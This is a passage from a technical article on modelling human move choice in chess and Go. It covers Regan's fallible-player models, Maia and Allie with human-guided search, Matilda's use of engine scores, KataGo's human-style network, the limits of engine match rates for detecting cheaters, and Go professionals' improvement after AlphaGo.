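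Regan and Haworth fitted the two numbers to games between players with nearly equal ratings. They used the engine Rybka 3 at a depth of 13 and skipped the first eight turns of each game. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009.

| Players' rating | s | c | Engine's first choice played: model | Engine's first choice played: actual | Actual scaled loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
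| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 44.0% | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.9% | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 52.3% | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.2% | 56.3% | 0.056 |

In a level position with only two legal moves, one a fifth of a pawn worse than the other, the model predicts that the 2700-rated player will choose the better move 74% of the time and the 1600-rated player 67%. Such small differences add up over a game.

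The fit also carries over to new games. Regan and Biswas used it to turn the quality of a player's moves into a rating, and applied this to world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, which were not in the training data. Over more than 21,000 moves, it gave an average rating of 2728, compared with an actual average of about 2730. Their formula puts perfect play at 3475, but that is a long extrapolation, because one of Rybka's designers estimated that the engine at about this depth played roughly as well as a 2700-rated person.

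Regan's model assumes that improving a move's value never makes it less popular, so the engine's first choice is always the most popular move. Regan and Biswas doubt this assumption because it conflicts with the idea that weaker players prefer weaker moves. The Maia results confirm that it is wrong in many positions, because if it were right, no predictor could beat one that always named the engine's first choice. Regan's model can still get the totals right, because an average over thousands of positions can be accurate even when individual predictions are not.

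Players' sensitivity to the value of a move also changes during a game. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, examined about 700,000 moves and found that people's average error grew as either side's advantage grew. The effect was much weaker in games between computers. People's larger errors could be rational, because losing a pawn barely affects the result of a game that is already nearly decided.

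Regan and colleagues tested that explanation on games between players at least 150 rating points apart. The weaker player is the underdog even when the position is level, so if people took risks according to their chances of winning, the evaluation at which they erred least should have shifted, but it stayed at zero. This suggests that people partly judge the difference between moves in proportion to the size of the advantage, regardless of how that difference affects their chances of winning.

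### Where the disagreement comes from

Many human moves that differ from the engine's top choice aren't mistakes, because several moves can be equally good. *When is a Law “Natural”?* (Regan, 2012) reports that Rybka rated two or more moves as tied for best in over 13% of positions. When two moves had the same value, about 58% of players who chose one of them picked the one Rybka listed first, so the choice wasn't random. This preference held at every rating and even when both moves were bad.

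Regan tentatively suggests that the first-listed move often looked better early in the engine's search, and that people notice the same superficial difference. In the fallible-player model, players choose between moves of equal value by habit alone. If 58% of players choose one of two tied moves and 42% choose the other, an engine that always picks the less popular move matches 42% of their choices instead of 58%, and plays no better for it. Across 13% of positions, this would lower its overall accuracy by about two percentage points.

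Near the end of a decided game, many moves lead to the same result. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to measure how often players made moves that lost more than three points. The rate was 5.0% for professionals and 21.0% for a mixed group of tournament engines, although the engines were stronger. Engines of this kind maximise the chance of winning, so once far ahead they give up points for safety. They also play on in hopeless positions, where people resign. When Cerioli and colleagues counted only moves made before either side's winning chance passed 90%, the rates were 4.4% for professionals and 2.1% for engines.

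Some mistakes look good to nearly everyone. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) describes a capture that contributed to Vladimir Kramnik's loss to Viswanathan Anand in the 2008 world championship match. Stockfish rated the capture favourably at search depths of 9 to 14 plies, but rated it a mistake at 15. An engine that stopped at 14 plies would probably have chosen the same move as Kramnik, while a stronger engine that searched deeper would not.

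Tamal Biswas, Regan's co-author, measured how often people miss the best move in such positions. Players rated around 2700 found it about 70% of the time when its value hardly changed as the engine searched deeper. When the move looked poor until late in the search, they found it 30% of the time. If many of the other players chose the same tempting alternative, it was the most popular move.

Regan and Biswas also compared players' mistakes with the best moves at each search depth. On average, the mistake looked better in a shallow search and the best move looked better in a deeper one. The depth at which the best move began to look better rose steadily with the players' ratings, but it was barely above 10 plies for the best players. Because these mistakes are systematic, a model can learn them.

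Regan tried adding the player's depth of thought to his model as a third number, but couldn't get stable results. From many starting points, the fitted depth drifted towards zero however skilled the players were. He came to think that depth depends less on the person than on the position, because people stop searching once a move seems good enough.

Differences between players affect how large the gap appears. Suppose half the players in the three-move example have L = 0.2 and half have L = 0.05. Together, 51.0% of them play A and 47.3% play B. A predictor without information about the player's type should choose A, as a perfect player would, so the gap is zero. A predictor given the type chooses B for the first group and A for the second, and matches 66.8% of moves. The gap is then almost 16 points, although the players behave the same way in both cases. Giving a human-move model more information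 about the player can therefore widen its lead over engines.

Players' habits come largely from other people. Stanford University's *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice* notes that players learn by studying the moves of top players, which can keep a familiar move popular even when a better one is available. Habits can also shift towards the moves that engines prefer. In *PGD*, Gao (2022) used KataGo to analyse 98,043 professional Go games and found that agreement with the program's preferred moves grew sharply after 2016 in the first 50 moves of a game. It grew much less in later moves, which are harder to copy. As players' habits change in this way, an unchanged engine can therefore become better at predicting their moves.

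Players who are short of time are less able to correct their habits, so the move they are likely to play changes even though the best move does not. In most chess tournaments, players must complete 40 moves before they receive more time, and many have used most of their allowance by move 30. *When is a Law “Natural”?* reports that the average error rises steadily until move 40 and then drops sharply. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that mistakes on turns 26 to 40 could be exposed by a shallower search than those on turns 9 to 25.

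### Do experts err on half their moves?

The blogger Gavin Leech reasoned that professional Go players must make suboptimal moves at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person and chooses a different move from a professional's in about half of positions. He argued that experts in messier fields should make suboptimal decisions at least as often, since Go's simple rules and clear feedback should have helped people master it unusually well.

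Disagreement with a program does not by itself show that a professional made a mistake, because professionals also disagree with weaker programs. The network that Silver and colleagues trained on games by human amateurs missed 45.7% of the same professional moves, and nobody would conclude that all of those moves were mistakes.

The earlier formulas make the point more exact. The rate at which a perfect player disagrees with people is the average of

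1 − p(a*) = [1 − max p(a)] + [max p(a) − p(a*)].

A program's disagreement with human moves has two parts. The first is the disagreement that even a perfect predictor of human moves can't avoid, and the second is the extra disagreement that comes from aiming for the best move instead of the most popular one. If we use the imitation network as a stand-in for the best predictor, AlphaGo Zero's disagreement of about 50% consists of 45.7 percentage points of the first kind and three to five of the second.

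The true split is less lopsided, since a better predictor would shrink the first part. Jacob and colleagues tested four imitation networks without search on a different collection of professional games, and the networks matched between 54.7% and 57.8% of moves. Professionals evidently disagree with each other a good deal, or at least in ways that no network has learned to predict.

Leech's argument also holds only if AlphaGo Zero's choice is the only good move. By the same reasoning, Leela and Stockfish would both err in the 53% of positions where they choose different moves. Even a superhuman program's choice is not always correct. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis that tested the program on endgames with known solutions, reports that it succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against an exact solver. Moreover, the 50% figure is for AlphaGo Zero's network without search, which is far weaker than the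 full program.

A reader of Leech's post raised the problem of safe moves, since AlphaGo played conservatively when it was ahead. In his March 2018 reply, Leech acknowledged that his argument had another big problem, which is that it treats a game as a set of independent moves. A player's moves often belong to a plan, and a move that fits one plan may be wrong for another. The best move may also be best only for a player who can find the right continuation. For example, a sacrifice that wins only if followed by five exact moves is a poor choice for a player who would miss one of them.

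A better test of expertise is how much a player's moves lower the chance of winning. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared 750,990 moves by Go professionals with the choices of a strong program. Before such programs became publicly available in 2017, the average professional move lowered the chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards, this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. If professionals had differed from the program on half their moves before 2017, each differing move would have lowered the chance of winning by about five percentage points on average.

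That average probably reflects many harmless differences and a few serious ones. Consistent with this, Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals lost more than three points on only about one move in 20. Such errors were almost absent in the first 40 moves, but their rate reached nearly 15% late in the endgame. These figures depend on KataGo's evaluations, which may favour programs built like it.

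The results in chess are similar. Regan and Haworth found that 2700-rated players differed from Rybka on 43.7% of moves, but their average loss was 0.056 pawns on the scaled measure, or about an eighth of a pawn for each difference. Players rated 1600 differed on 57.1% of moves and lost about a quarter of a pawn for each difference. Their match rate was 13 percentage points lower than the stronger players', but their average loss was almost two and a half times as large, so average loss separates the two groups far more clearly than match rate does.

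Some moves affect the result of a game much more than others. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a strength of 1500 and let a full-strength version replace some of White's moves. Without help, White scored about 0.51 per game. Replacing one move at a random point left the score at 0.512, and replacing five raised it to 0.585. Replacing a single well-chosen move raised it to 0.705. Weakened engines don't make the same kinds of mistakes as people, so the exact numbers may not carry over to human games, but playing a different move from the best player's at a random moment need not affect the result much.

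None of this shows that professionals play perfectly half the time. Lantz's *Go Lives* reports that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its games against professionals even after giving them a two-stone handicap, worth 18 or 19 points. If each side makes 75 to 100 moves, a professional who loses such a game has lost at least a fifth of a point per move compared with the program. Go scores count whole points, so if half of a professional's moves lost points, the loss against perfect play would be at least half a point per move, or about 40 to 50 points per game. The handicap games can't rule out a loss that large, because they set only a minimum and FineArt may itself fall short of perfect play. Leech's figure could still be right, but AlphaGo Zero's match rate is not evidence for it.

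## Can search make a program both stronger and better at predicting people?

In chess and Go, search can make a program both stronger and better at predicting people if a human policy guides the search and the search stays fairly close to that policy. Jacob and colleagues added a short search to the Maia network for 1900-rated players. With search, the network's accuracy at predicting those players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and it won 88% of its games against the same network without search. When they let the search move further from the human policy, the program became even stronger but predicted people less well.

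### How the search balances value against human habits

The search is the kind that AlphaGo Zero uses, but a human policy supplies the move probabilities. Researchers call the constant in the search formula's bonus c_puct. With c standing for c_puct, each simulation tries the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. N is the number of simulations from this position so far, and n(a) is the number that went through move a. τ(a) is the probability that the human policy gives move a.

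Let π(a) be the share of simulations that went through move a. The bonus is then roughly λτ(a)/π(a), where λ = c/√N. It is large when the search has tried a move less often than people would play it, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more. If the values stayed fixed, the search would keep switching between moves until the sum was about the same for all of them. Calling that common sum α gives

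π(a) = λτ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that these probabilities maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ × KL(τ‖π).

The search therefore favours moves of high value, minus a penalty for departing from the human policy. A large c_puct makes the penalty heavy, and the program plays almost exactly as the human policy would. As c_puct approaches zero, the program simply picks the move with the highest estimated value. (Jacob and colleagues print a plus sign before the penalty, but the search stays close to the human policy only if the sign is a minus.)

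The three-move position from the previous section shows the effect. On the search's scale, move A is worth 0.20, B is worth 0 and C is worth −0.60. Suppose the human policy gives them probabilities of 20%, 65% and 15%. The table gives the formula's results for a search of 50 simulations. The first simulation evaluates the position itself, so N is 49 and λ is c_puct divided by seven.

| c_puct | λ | Plays A (best) | Plays B | Plays C |
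|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy alone | – | 20.0% | 65.0% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 23.6% | 65.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 27.4% | 64.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 40.8% | 54.6% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 60.0% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 77.4% | 21.3% | 1.3% |

The program's first choice changes from B to A when c_puct falls below about 1.5. This change makes the program stronger in this position, but it improves prediction only if more people play A than B.

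The KL divergence here is KL(τ‖π), from the human policy τ to the search's policy π. The exponential formula in the previous section comes from the reverse direction. The difference matters most for bad moves. KL(τ‖π) becomes infinite if the search gives no probability to a move that people sometimes play, so bad moves that people sometimes play keep some probability. In the bottom row, C still has 1.3%, while the exponential formula with the same λ would give it less than 0.001%. Jacob and colleagues used the exponential version for the board game Diplomacy and write that the exact form of the penalty was not critical in their work.

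The number of simulations also affects the balance, because λ is c/√N. With the same c_puct, a longer search departs further from the human policy. When c_puct is 2, λ is 0.29 after 50 simulations but only 0.05 after 1,600. Keeping λ at 0.29 over the longer search would require a c_puct of about 11. A claim that search helps or hurts prediction is therefore hard to interpret without both c_puct and the number of simulations.

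The formula is also only approximate for short searches. Grill and colleagues proved a limit on how far visit shares can be from the formula's probabilities if those probabilities stay fixed during the search. With 50 simulations and 30 legal moves, the limit is a very loose 37 percentage points for any one move. They recommend using the formula's probabilities instead of the visit counts, which they found worked better with few simulations.

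### Accuracy and strength rise together, then separate

Jacob and colleagues tested three of the original Maia networks, for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. Each already had a value output, trained on the results of human games, so the search needed no information from an engine. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. Every search ran 50 simulations, and the program predicted the move the search had visited most.

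To measure strength, the researchers had the program with search play 1,000 games at each setting against the same network without search. Both sides picked moves at random, weighted by the probability they gave each move.

| c_puct | Chess: moves of 1900-rated players matched | Chess: score against the network alone | Go: professional moves matched | Go: score against the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
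| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c_puct to 2 improves both the program's strength and its accuracy at predicting human moves. Lowering it further makes the program stronger but less accurate. At 1, it still predicts people better than the network does without search, but at 0.5, the strongest setting, it matches fewer human moves than the network alone.

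The accuracy gains are small but well measured, with a standard error of about 0.1 points or less.

By the Elo formula, a score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 points. Part of that lead could have come from how the network chose its moves. As the *Transcendence* experiment showed, a network that samples moves at a temperature of 1 repeats people's individual errors, and a search could beat it just by concentrating on the popular moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore repeated the games with both sides at a temperature of 0.3, which removes many of those errors. With c_puct at 10, the scores fell by about ten percentage points, to 62.4% in chess and 63.3% in Go. With c_puct at 2, they fell by only about two, to 86.1% and 85.3%, so most of the gain at that setting must come from better judgement of the moves.

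These were still games between a program and a version of itself, and such matches can exaggerate differences in strength. Jacob and colleagues didn't test their programs against people.

Search also improves negative log-likelihood, but in a narrower range of settings. Visit counts are unsuitable for this measure because a search of 50 simulations sometimes never tries the move that the person played, which makes the loss infinite. Jacob and colleagues used the formula's probabilities instead. With search, the loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418 for 1900-rated chess players (c_puct of 2) and from 1.388 to 1.359 for Go (c_puct of 5).

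With c_puct at 1, the program predicted the human move correctly more often than it did without search, but its losses, 1.443 and 1.391, were no better, probably because it had become too confident. Someone who needs accurate probabilities, for example to estimate how often people will blunder, should therefore search more cautiously than someone who needs only the most likely move.

### Why search can improve a prediction

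If the human policy already gave every move its true probability, no search could improve its predictions. The gains therefore show that search added something the network lacked. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this was planning, and they also blame the lack of planning for the networks' weak play.

Their other measurements support this. Search raised accuracy by 0.2 points for 1100-rated players, 0.5 for 1500-rated players and 1.1 for 1900-rated players. The best c_puct was 5 for the two weaker groups and 2 for the strongest. A lower c_puct lets smaller differences in value change the program's choice. The lower setting for the strongest group therefore fits the idea that better players notice smaller differences, as Regan and Haworth's sensitivity numbers also suggested.

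Search also helped more in slower games, where people have more time to calculate. For 1900-rated players, it added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. For 1500-rated players, the gains were 0.2 and 0.7 points. There were few games at the slowest time limit, and the accuracies there have standard errors of around half a point, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the trend across all the time limits is clearer.

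Search helped each network most when it was predicting players rated above its training band. Adding search to Maia 1100 brought its choices closer to those of better players, even though it had never trained on their games. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the changes search makes to a human policy resemble, or at least correlate with, the changes people make as they improve.

That is quite different from the 2020 test of Stockfish, where gains in strength were "largely orthogonal" to human improvement. Stockfish searches positions without regard to what people would consider. A search guided by a human policy runs most of its simulations on moves that people find natural, and mainly corrects the choice among them. This difference probably contributes to the different results, but the two programs also judge positions differently, and no experiment has separated the two causes.

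### Why did search make the first Maia worse?

When McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, they found that search made it worse at predicting human moves. Ten simulations per move lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and running more simulations made no further difference.

Jacob and colleagues used the same Maia networks, so their results show that search doesn't always harm prediction. They report using a different range of parameters, and they say a related report by the Maia team used a standard engine's parameters. Those are chosen to win games, so they may well lie past the peak of the curve.

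This explanation is hard to check because neither the Maia paper nor its supplement gives c_puct or the other search settings. The formula suggests that c_puct would have to be very low. With Jacob and colleagues' most aggressive setting, a c_puct of 0.5 and 50 simulations, Maia 1100 lost only 3.7 points and Maia 1900 only 0.8. A ten-simulation search would need a c_puct of about 0.2 to depart as far from the human policy, and a still lower value to lose 5 to 10 points.

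It is also puzzling that accuracy didn't change with more simulations. Going from ten simulations to 50 at the same c_puct cuts λ by more than half. When Jacob and colleagues halved λ by lowering c_puct from 1 to 0.5, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for Maia 1100 and 1.4 for Maia 1900.

The provisional value a search gives to moves it hasn't tried may also have contributed. Jacob and colleagues note that programs set this value differently. Some treat an untried move as a loss, while others start from the average value of the position, sometimes with a deduction. Jacob and colleagues used the average of the moves already tried. With ten simulations and perhaps 30 legal moves, most moves remain untried, so the provisional value can strongly affect which moves the search explores. If it were too high, the search would try many moves once each, and the most visited move would be nearly arbitrary.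 This is speculation, but it would explain a large drop after very few simulations better than a low c_puct does.

### Allie's search against human opponents

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Allie, tested a similar search in games with people. Allie's move probabilities and value estimates both come from human games. Its network also predicts how long a person would think about each move, and these predictions have a correlation of 0.70 with actual thinking times. Allie's adaptive search runs more simulations when the predicted thinking time is longer, averaging 50 per move. To keep longer searches from departing further from the human policy, they raise the constant c in proportion to the square root of the number of simulations, which keeps λ the same.

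Allie's adaptive search raised its move-matching accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%. That is a much smaller gain than Maia 1900's, but the figure covers players of all ratings, and the improvement appeared mainly at 2300 and above. Allie also predicts moves better than Maia without search, so search may have fewer errors to correct. It is unclear how much search would help Maia-3, which predicts people better than Allie does. CSSLab has released Maia-3's weights in a form that runs as a chess engine, but there appears to be no published test of it with this kind of search.

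Search had a much larger effect on Allie's strength. Each program in the table below adjusted its play to its opponent's rating. For each 200-point band of opponent ratings, Zhang and colleagues calculated the program's performance rating, which is the rating its score implied. The gap is the difference between that rating and the opponents' average.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
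|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the opponent's rating | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. With adaptive search, its performance against 2500-rated players rose by almost 400 points, to about their level. Unlike Jacob and colleagues' experiments, these tests were against people, and they confirm that a program can overcome much of the weakness of pure imitation without learning from an engine.

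The same search added only about 60 points against 1100-rated players, which suits a program meant to match its opponent. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may be because Allie's value estimates take the players' ratings into account. Between weak players, a small advantage often disappears a few moves later, so a good estimate of the result differs little between reasonable moves, and the human policy determines most choices. Between strong players, the same advantage changes the expected result more, so the search is more likely to override the policy.

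The adaptive and fixed searches had the same accuracy, 55.9%, but differed by 210 points in performance against 2500-rated players. If that difference is accurate, the extra simulations must have mattered in too few positions to affect the average accuracy, much as a few tactical moves separated AlphaGo's early networks. It also means that move-matching accuracy can stay the same when a program gets much better at imitating a player's strength.

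Players still complained that Allie blundered late in the game and paused for a long time when there was only one reasonable move. They knew they were playing a program, which may have affected what they noticed.

### KataGo's human-style mode

KataGo learned only from games against itself, as Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Jacob and colleagues tested three of its networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. The smallest matched about 35% of professional moves and the two larger ones each matched about 43%, all far below the 57.8% matched by the network trained on professional games.

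In July 2024, the project added a second network, trained on human games. The project's page *Extra Networks* describes it as predicting the moves of players of all ranks and periods. A user can set it to imitate a given rank or, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, professional play in a given year back to 1800. Its predictions include a sharp change between 2017 and 2018 in how professionals used the 3-3 invasion, when they were learning from the new programs.

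The release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare the human-trained network's predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (in Go, reading means calculating ahead). They warn that the predictions will be less accurate for high dan players, who read well. Jacob and colleagues found the same weakness in chess networks without search.

The human-trained network normally runs alongside KataGo's usual one, so a search can combine human move probabilities with an engine's evaluation of positions. A later release, *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes*, includes example settings for very strong, "possibly mildly-superhuman" play that keeps some human style. The announcement described testing as very early, and neither it nor the release notes include figures for accuracy or strength.

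The results for Maia and Allie may not carry over to this combination. Their value estimates came from human games, so they probably shared many of the misjudgements of the players they were predicting. KataGo's usual network can correctly rate a popular move as bad when hardly any human player would. A search using those values would drop the move, which would make it stronger but worse at predicting people. The best setting for prediction may therefore be closer to the human policy than it was for Maia. Repeating Jacob and colleagues' test with each kind of value estimate could find it.

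## Do the best human players choose moves more like an engine's?

Strong chess players choose an engine's top move more often than weaker players do, but a model of human play still predicts their moves better than an engine does. In games on Lichess, players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's top move about 49% of the time, while Maia-3's top prediction matched about 61% of moves by players at that level. A predictor that uses both is more accurate still. Since professional Go players began studying with AI programs, their openings have moved closer to the programs' choices, so a model of human play can go out of date.

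### How Matilda combines a human policy with an engine

The searches that improved Maia's and Allie's predictions took their value estimates from human games. Carlson's chess program Matilda uses an engine's evaluations instead and learns from human games how much they should change a prediction.

Matilda starts from the middle-sized version of Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained on human blitz games, and leaves that network unchanged. In each position, it takes the 16 moves with the highest Maia-3 probabilities. Even for players rated above 3000, 99.7% of the moves played are among these 16. Stockfish then scores the 16 moves with a search 14 plies deep. A small network takes Maia-3's probabilities, Stockfish's scores and the game's time limit, and produces an adjustment d for each move. Matilda multiplies Maia-3's probability for each move by e^d and rescales the results so that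 they add up to one.

Suppose Maia-3 gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and Stockfish finds that the first move loses a piece. If the network's adjustments are −1.5, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities become 14%, 61% and 25%. The second move becomes the prediction, but the blunder keeps some probability because people sometimes play it.

Training raises the probability of the move the person made, so the network learns to follow Stockfish only as far as people's moves agree with it. All the adjustments are zero before training, so Matilda starts as an exact copy of Maia-3.

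### How much engine scores improve the predictions

Carlson tested Matilda on about 1.56 million positions from Lichess blitz and rapid games. The table shows how much Matilda reduced Maia-3's negative log-likelihood. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment that isolated the effect of the engine scores.

| Players' rating | Positions | Reduction in loss, full Matilda | Reduction due to Stockfish's scores | Reduction due to Leela's scores |
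|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 to 2600 | 723,280 | 0.5% | – | – |
| 2600 to 2700 | 283,467 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2700 to 2800 | 113,470 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 2800 to 2900 | 313,492 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900 to 3000 | 89,426 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Above 3000 | 36,650 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The sudden rise at 2800 is probably due in large part to the experiment's design. Carlson supplied Stockfish's scores for every position from players above 2800. For players between 2500 and 2800, it supplied them only in rapid games, which make up a few percent of the positions. In the band from 2700 to 2800, Matilda reduced the loss by 0.4% in blitz, where it had no engine scores, and by 6.8% in rapid, where it had them. Part of the gain in rapid may come from adapting to slower games, since Maia-3 trained only on blitz. The experiment can't show how much engine scores would help predict the blitz moves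 of players below 2800.

Above 2800, where Matilda always had the scores, its advantage still grows steeply with rating. The mix of time limits exaggerates the result slightly, because about a quarter of the positions from players above 3000 come from rapid games. In blitz games alone, Matilda reduced the loss for these players by 18.5% and raised move-matching accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

To test whether the engine scores caused the improvement, Carlson trained pairs of models on the same games from the same random starting point, and gave the scores to only one model in each pair. The model without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so training on more games by elite players did little by itself. Stockfish's scores reduced the loss by a further 9.6% for players above 3000. These models had less training than the full Matilda, and Carlson didn't train a full-sized version without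 engine scores, so it is unclear how much of the 21.9% comes from the scores.

Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave almost the same benefit between 2800 and 3000. Above 3000, Leela's scores helped less than Stockfish's, perhaps because Carlson limited Leela to 800 positions per search. Deepening Stockfish's search from 14 to 21 plies also made little difference. The benefit stayed the same between 2800 and 3000, and rose from 18.0% to 19.9% above 3000 in an earlier version of Matilda, even though the 14-ply and 21-ply searches preferred different moves in about a third of positions. The network presumably relies more on which moves are clearly bad than on which of several good moves an engine ranks first.

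Lichess had labelled or flagged most of the accounts above 3000 as bots or rule-breakers, and engine users among them could have produced the whole pattern. Carlson removed 2,892 such accounts before training and testing. Some undetected cheaters may remain, and they would look like people who calculate extremely well. But Matilda's predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players above 3000, so a few cheaters can't explain the result.

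A group of 105 players is still small, and ten of them supplied 39% of the positions. Carlson trained each model once, so the reported margins of error leave out the variation between training runs.

Maia-3 is also a weak baseline at this level. During its training, all players above 2600 together counted for no more than a single 100-point band, so it had little chance to learn how 3200-rated players differ from 2700-rated ones. In one test position, raising both players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of its top move from 65% to 27%, which Carlson considers too large a change for the training data to justify. Some of Matilda's advantage may come from correcting errors like this. The paired models suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because the one without engine scores had the same chance to learn from elite games but gained almost nothing.

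### When strong players avoid a tempting mistake

Carlson also looked at positions where Maia-3's top prediction was at least a pawn worse than the best move. These made up about 5% of the positions from players rated above 2800. In these positions, the players chose Stockfish's top move roughly a third of the time, made the mistake Maia-3 predicted another third, and played a different move in the rest. Players rated above 3000 avoided the mistake 83% of the time.

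Stockfish's scores improved predictions most when the player found the best move in such a position, reducing the prediction loss by 41%. When the player chose any other move, the scores made predictions slightly worse. Carlson takes this as evidence that experts calculate, and that a network trained to recognise likely moves can't reproduce the calculation.

The conclusion is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if players did not calculate. Any model that shifts probability towards Stockfish's first choice will predict better where the player made that choice and worse where the player did not. The shift also improves predictions overall, and more so for stronger players, which is better evidence of calculation.

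Most of the net improvement came from the other 95% of positions, where Maia-3's first choice was reasonable. In those positions, players above 2800 chose Stockfish's first choice half the time. Matilda's gain therefore comes more from small preferences between decent moves than from detecting blunders.

### The same experiment in Go

Carlson built a Go version to test whether the result was specific to chess. It combined KataGo's network for predicting human moves with a search that used one of KataGo's ordinary networks. Carlson again compared paired models to isolate the effect of the search.

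| Players | Reduction in loss due to search | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KGS amateurs, 5 to 6 dan | −0.12% | −0.26% to 0.01% |
| KGS amateurs, 7 dan and above | 0.04% | −0.11% to 0.17% |
| Professionals, 2014–15 | 1.82% | 1.17% to 2.45% |
| Professionals, 2025 | 2.22% | 1.56% to 2.91% |

Search improved the predictions for professionals but not for amateurs. This resembles the chess result, but Carlson searched the two groups' positions differently. KataGo examined each of 16 candidate moves separately for professionals, but ran one shared search for amateurs, which left almost two thirds of the candidates without a score. The amateur predictions may not have improved because the network had less information about the candidate moves.

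The same kind of search was used to predict both groups of professionals, and the difference between the groups is within the margin of error. Professionals in 2014 and 2015 could not have learned from AlphaGo, yet search helped to predict their moves too, so they must have found many of the search's moves by their own calculation.

Professionals have learned openings from AI programs, but the paired models don't capture that change because they measure only what search adds to the predictions of KataGo's human network, which already predicts those openings. The share of professional moves that matched the search's first choice did rise, from about 33% in 2014–15 to about 36% in 2025.

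### Why match rates can't identify cheats

Chess sites want to know how often honest experts match an engine because some players secretly use one. According to Keren, Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, including a few that belonged to grandmasters. A player who copied every move from an engine would match it far more often than any honest player, so they would be easy to catch.

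Honest grandmasters vary in how often they choose an engine's top move. In the tournament games that Regan and Haworth studied, players rated 2700 chose Rybka's first choice 56.3% of the time. Lichess players rated above 2800 matched a different engine 49% of the time, but Lichess ratings run well above tournament ratings and the games are faster. Openings and forced recaptures also affect the rate, so two equally strong, honest players can have different match rates if they reach different kinds of positions.

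Careful cheating barely changes how often a player's moves match an engine's. Suppose an honest player makes 40 moves per game and matches the engine on 49% of them. The number of matches will typically vary by about three from game to game by chance. If the player takes one engine move per game, in a position where they would have chosen something else, that adds one match per game and raises the match rate to 51.5%.

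A difference of 2.5 percentage points reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 moves, or 40 games. Even then, about 2% of honest players would exceed the threshold by luck, which would mean many false accusations on a site with millions of players. The calculation also assumes the site knows exactly how often this player would match the engine without help.

A single well-chosen engine move can make a large difference, as in the earlier example. When Keren allowed two such moves in the same test between weakened engines, White's average score rose from about 0.51 to 0.82, a gain of roughly 250 Elo points.

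Keren notes that engine agreement alone has known pitfalls, and describes methods that also consider the difficulty of the position and the strength of the player, such as Regan's models of fallible choice. A model like Maia offers another comparison by estimating how likely an ordinary player is to find a given move. Matching the engine on a recapture that almost everyone would play is no evidence of cheating, but repeatedly finding strong moves that people of the same rating almost never play is much more suspicious. A single unlikely move is still weak evidence, since Lee Sedol found a 1-in-10,000 move against AlphaGo without help.

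### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

AI's effect on expert play is easier to see in Go, because programs went from well below the best professionals to well above them within a few years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) uses KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo's victory in 2016, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that had not appeared in earlier games. About 40% of the moves matched KataGo's choice. Further tests weigh against the idea that players had only memorised the programs' moves.

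A change after 2016 could have other causes, such as better coaching or a strong new generation. To find the cause, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves from Korean professional games between 2014 and 2020. They measured how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move chosen by Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaGo Zero.

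This gap averaged 3.52 percentage points over all the moves, but the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves raised the average.

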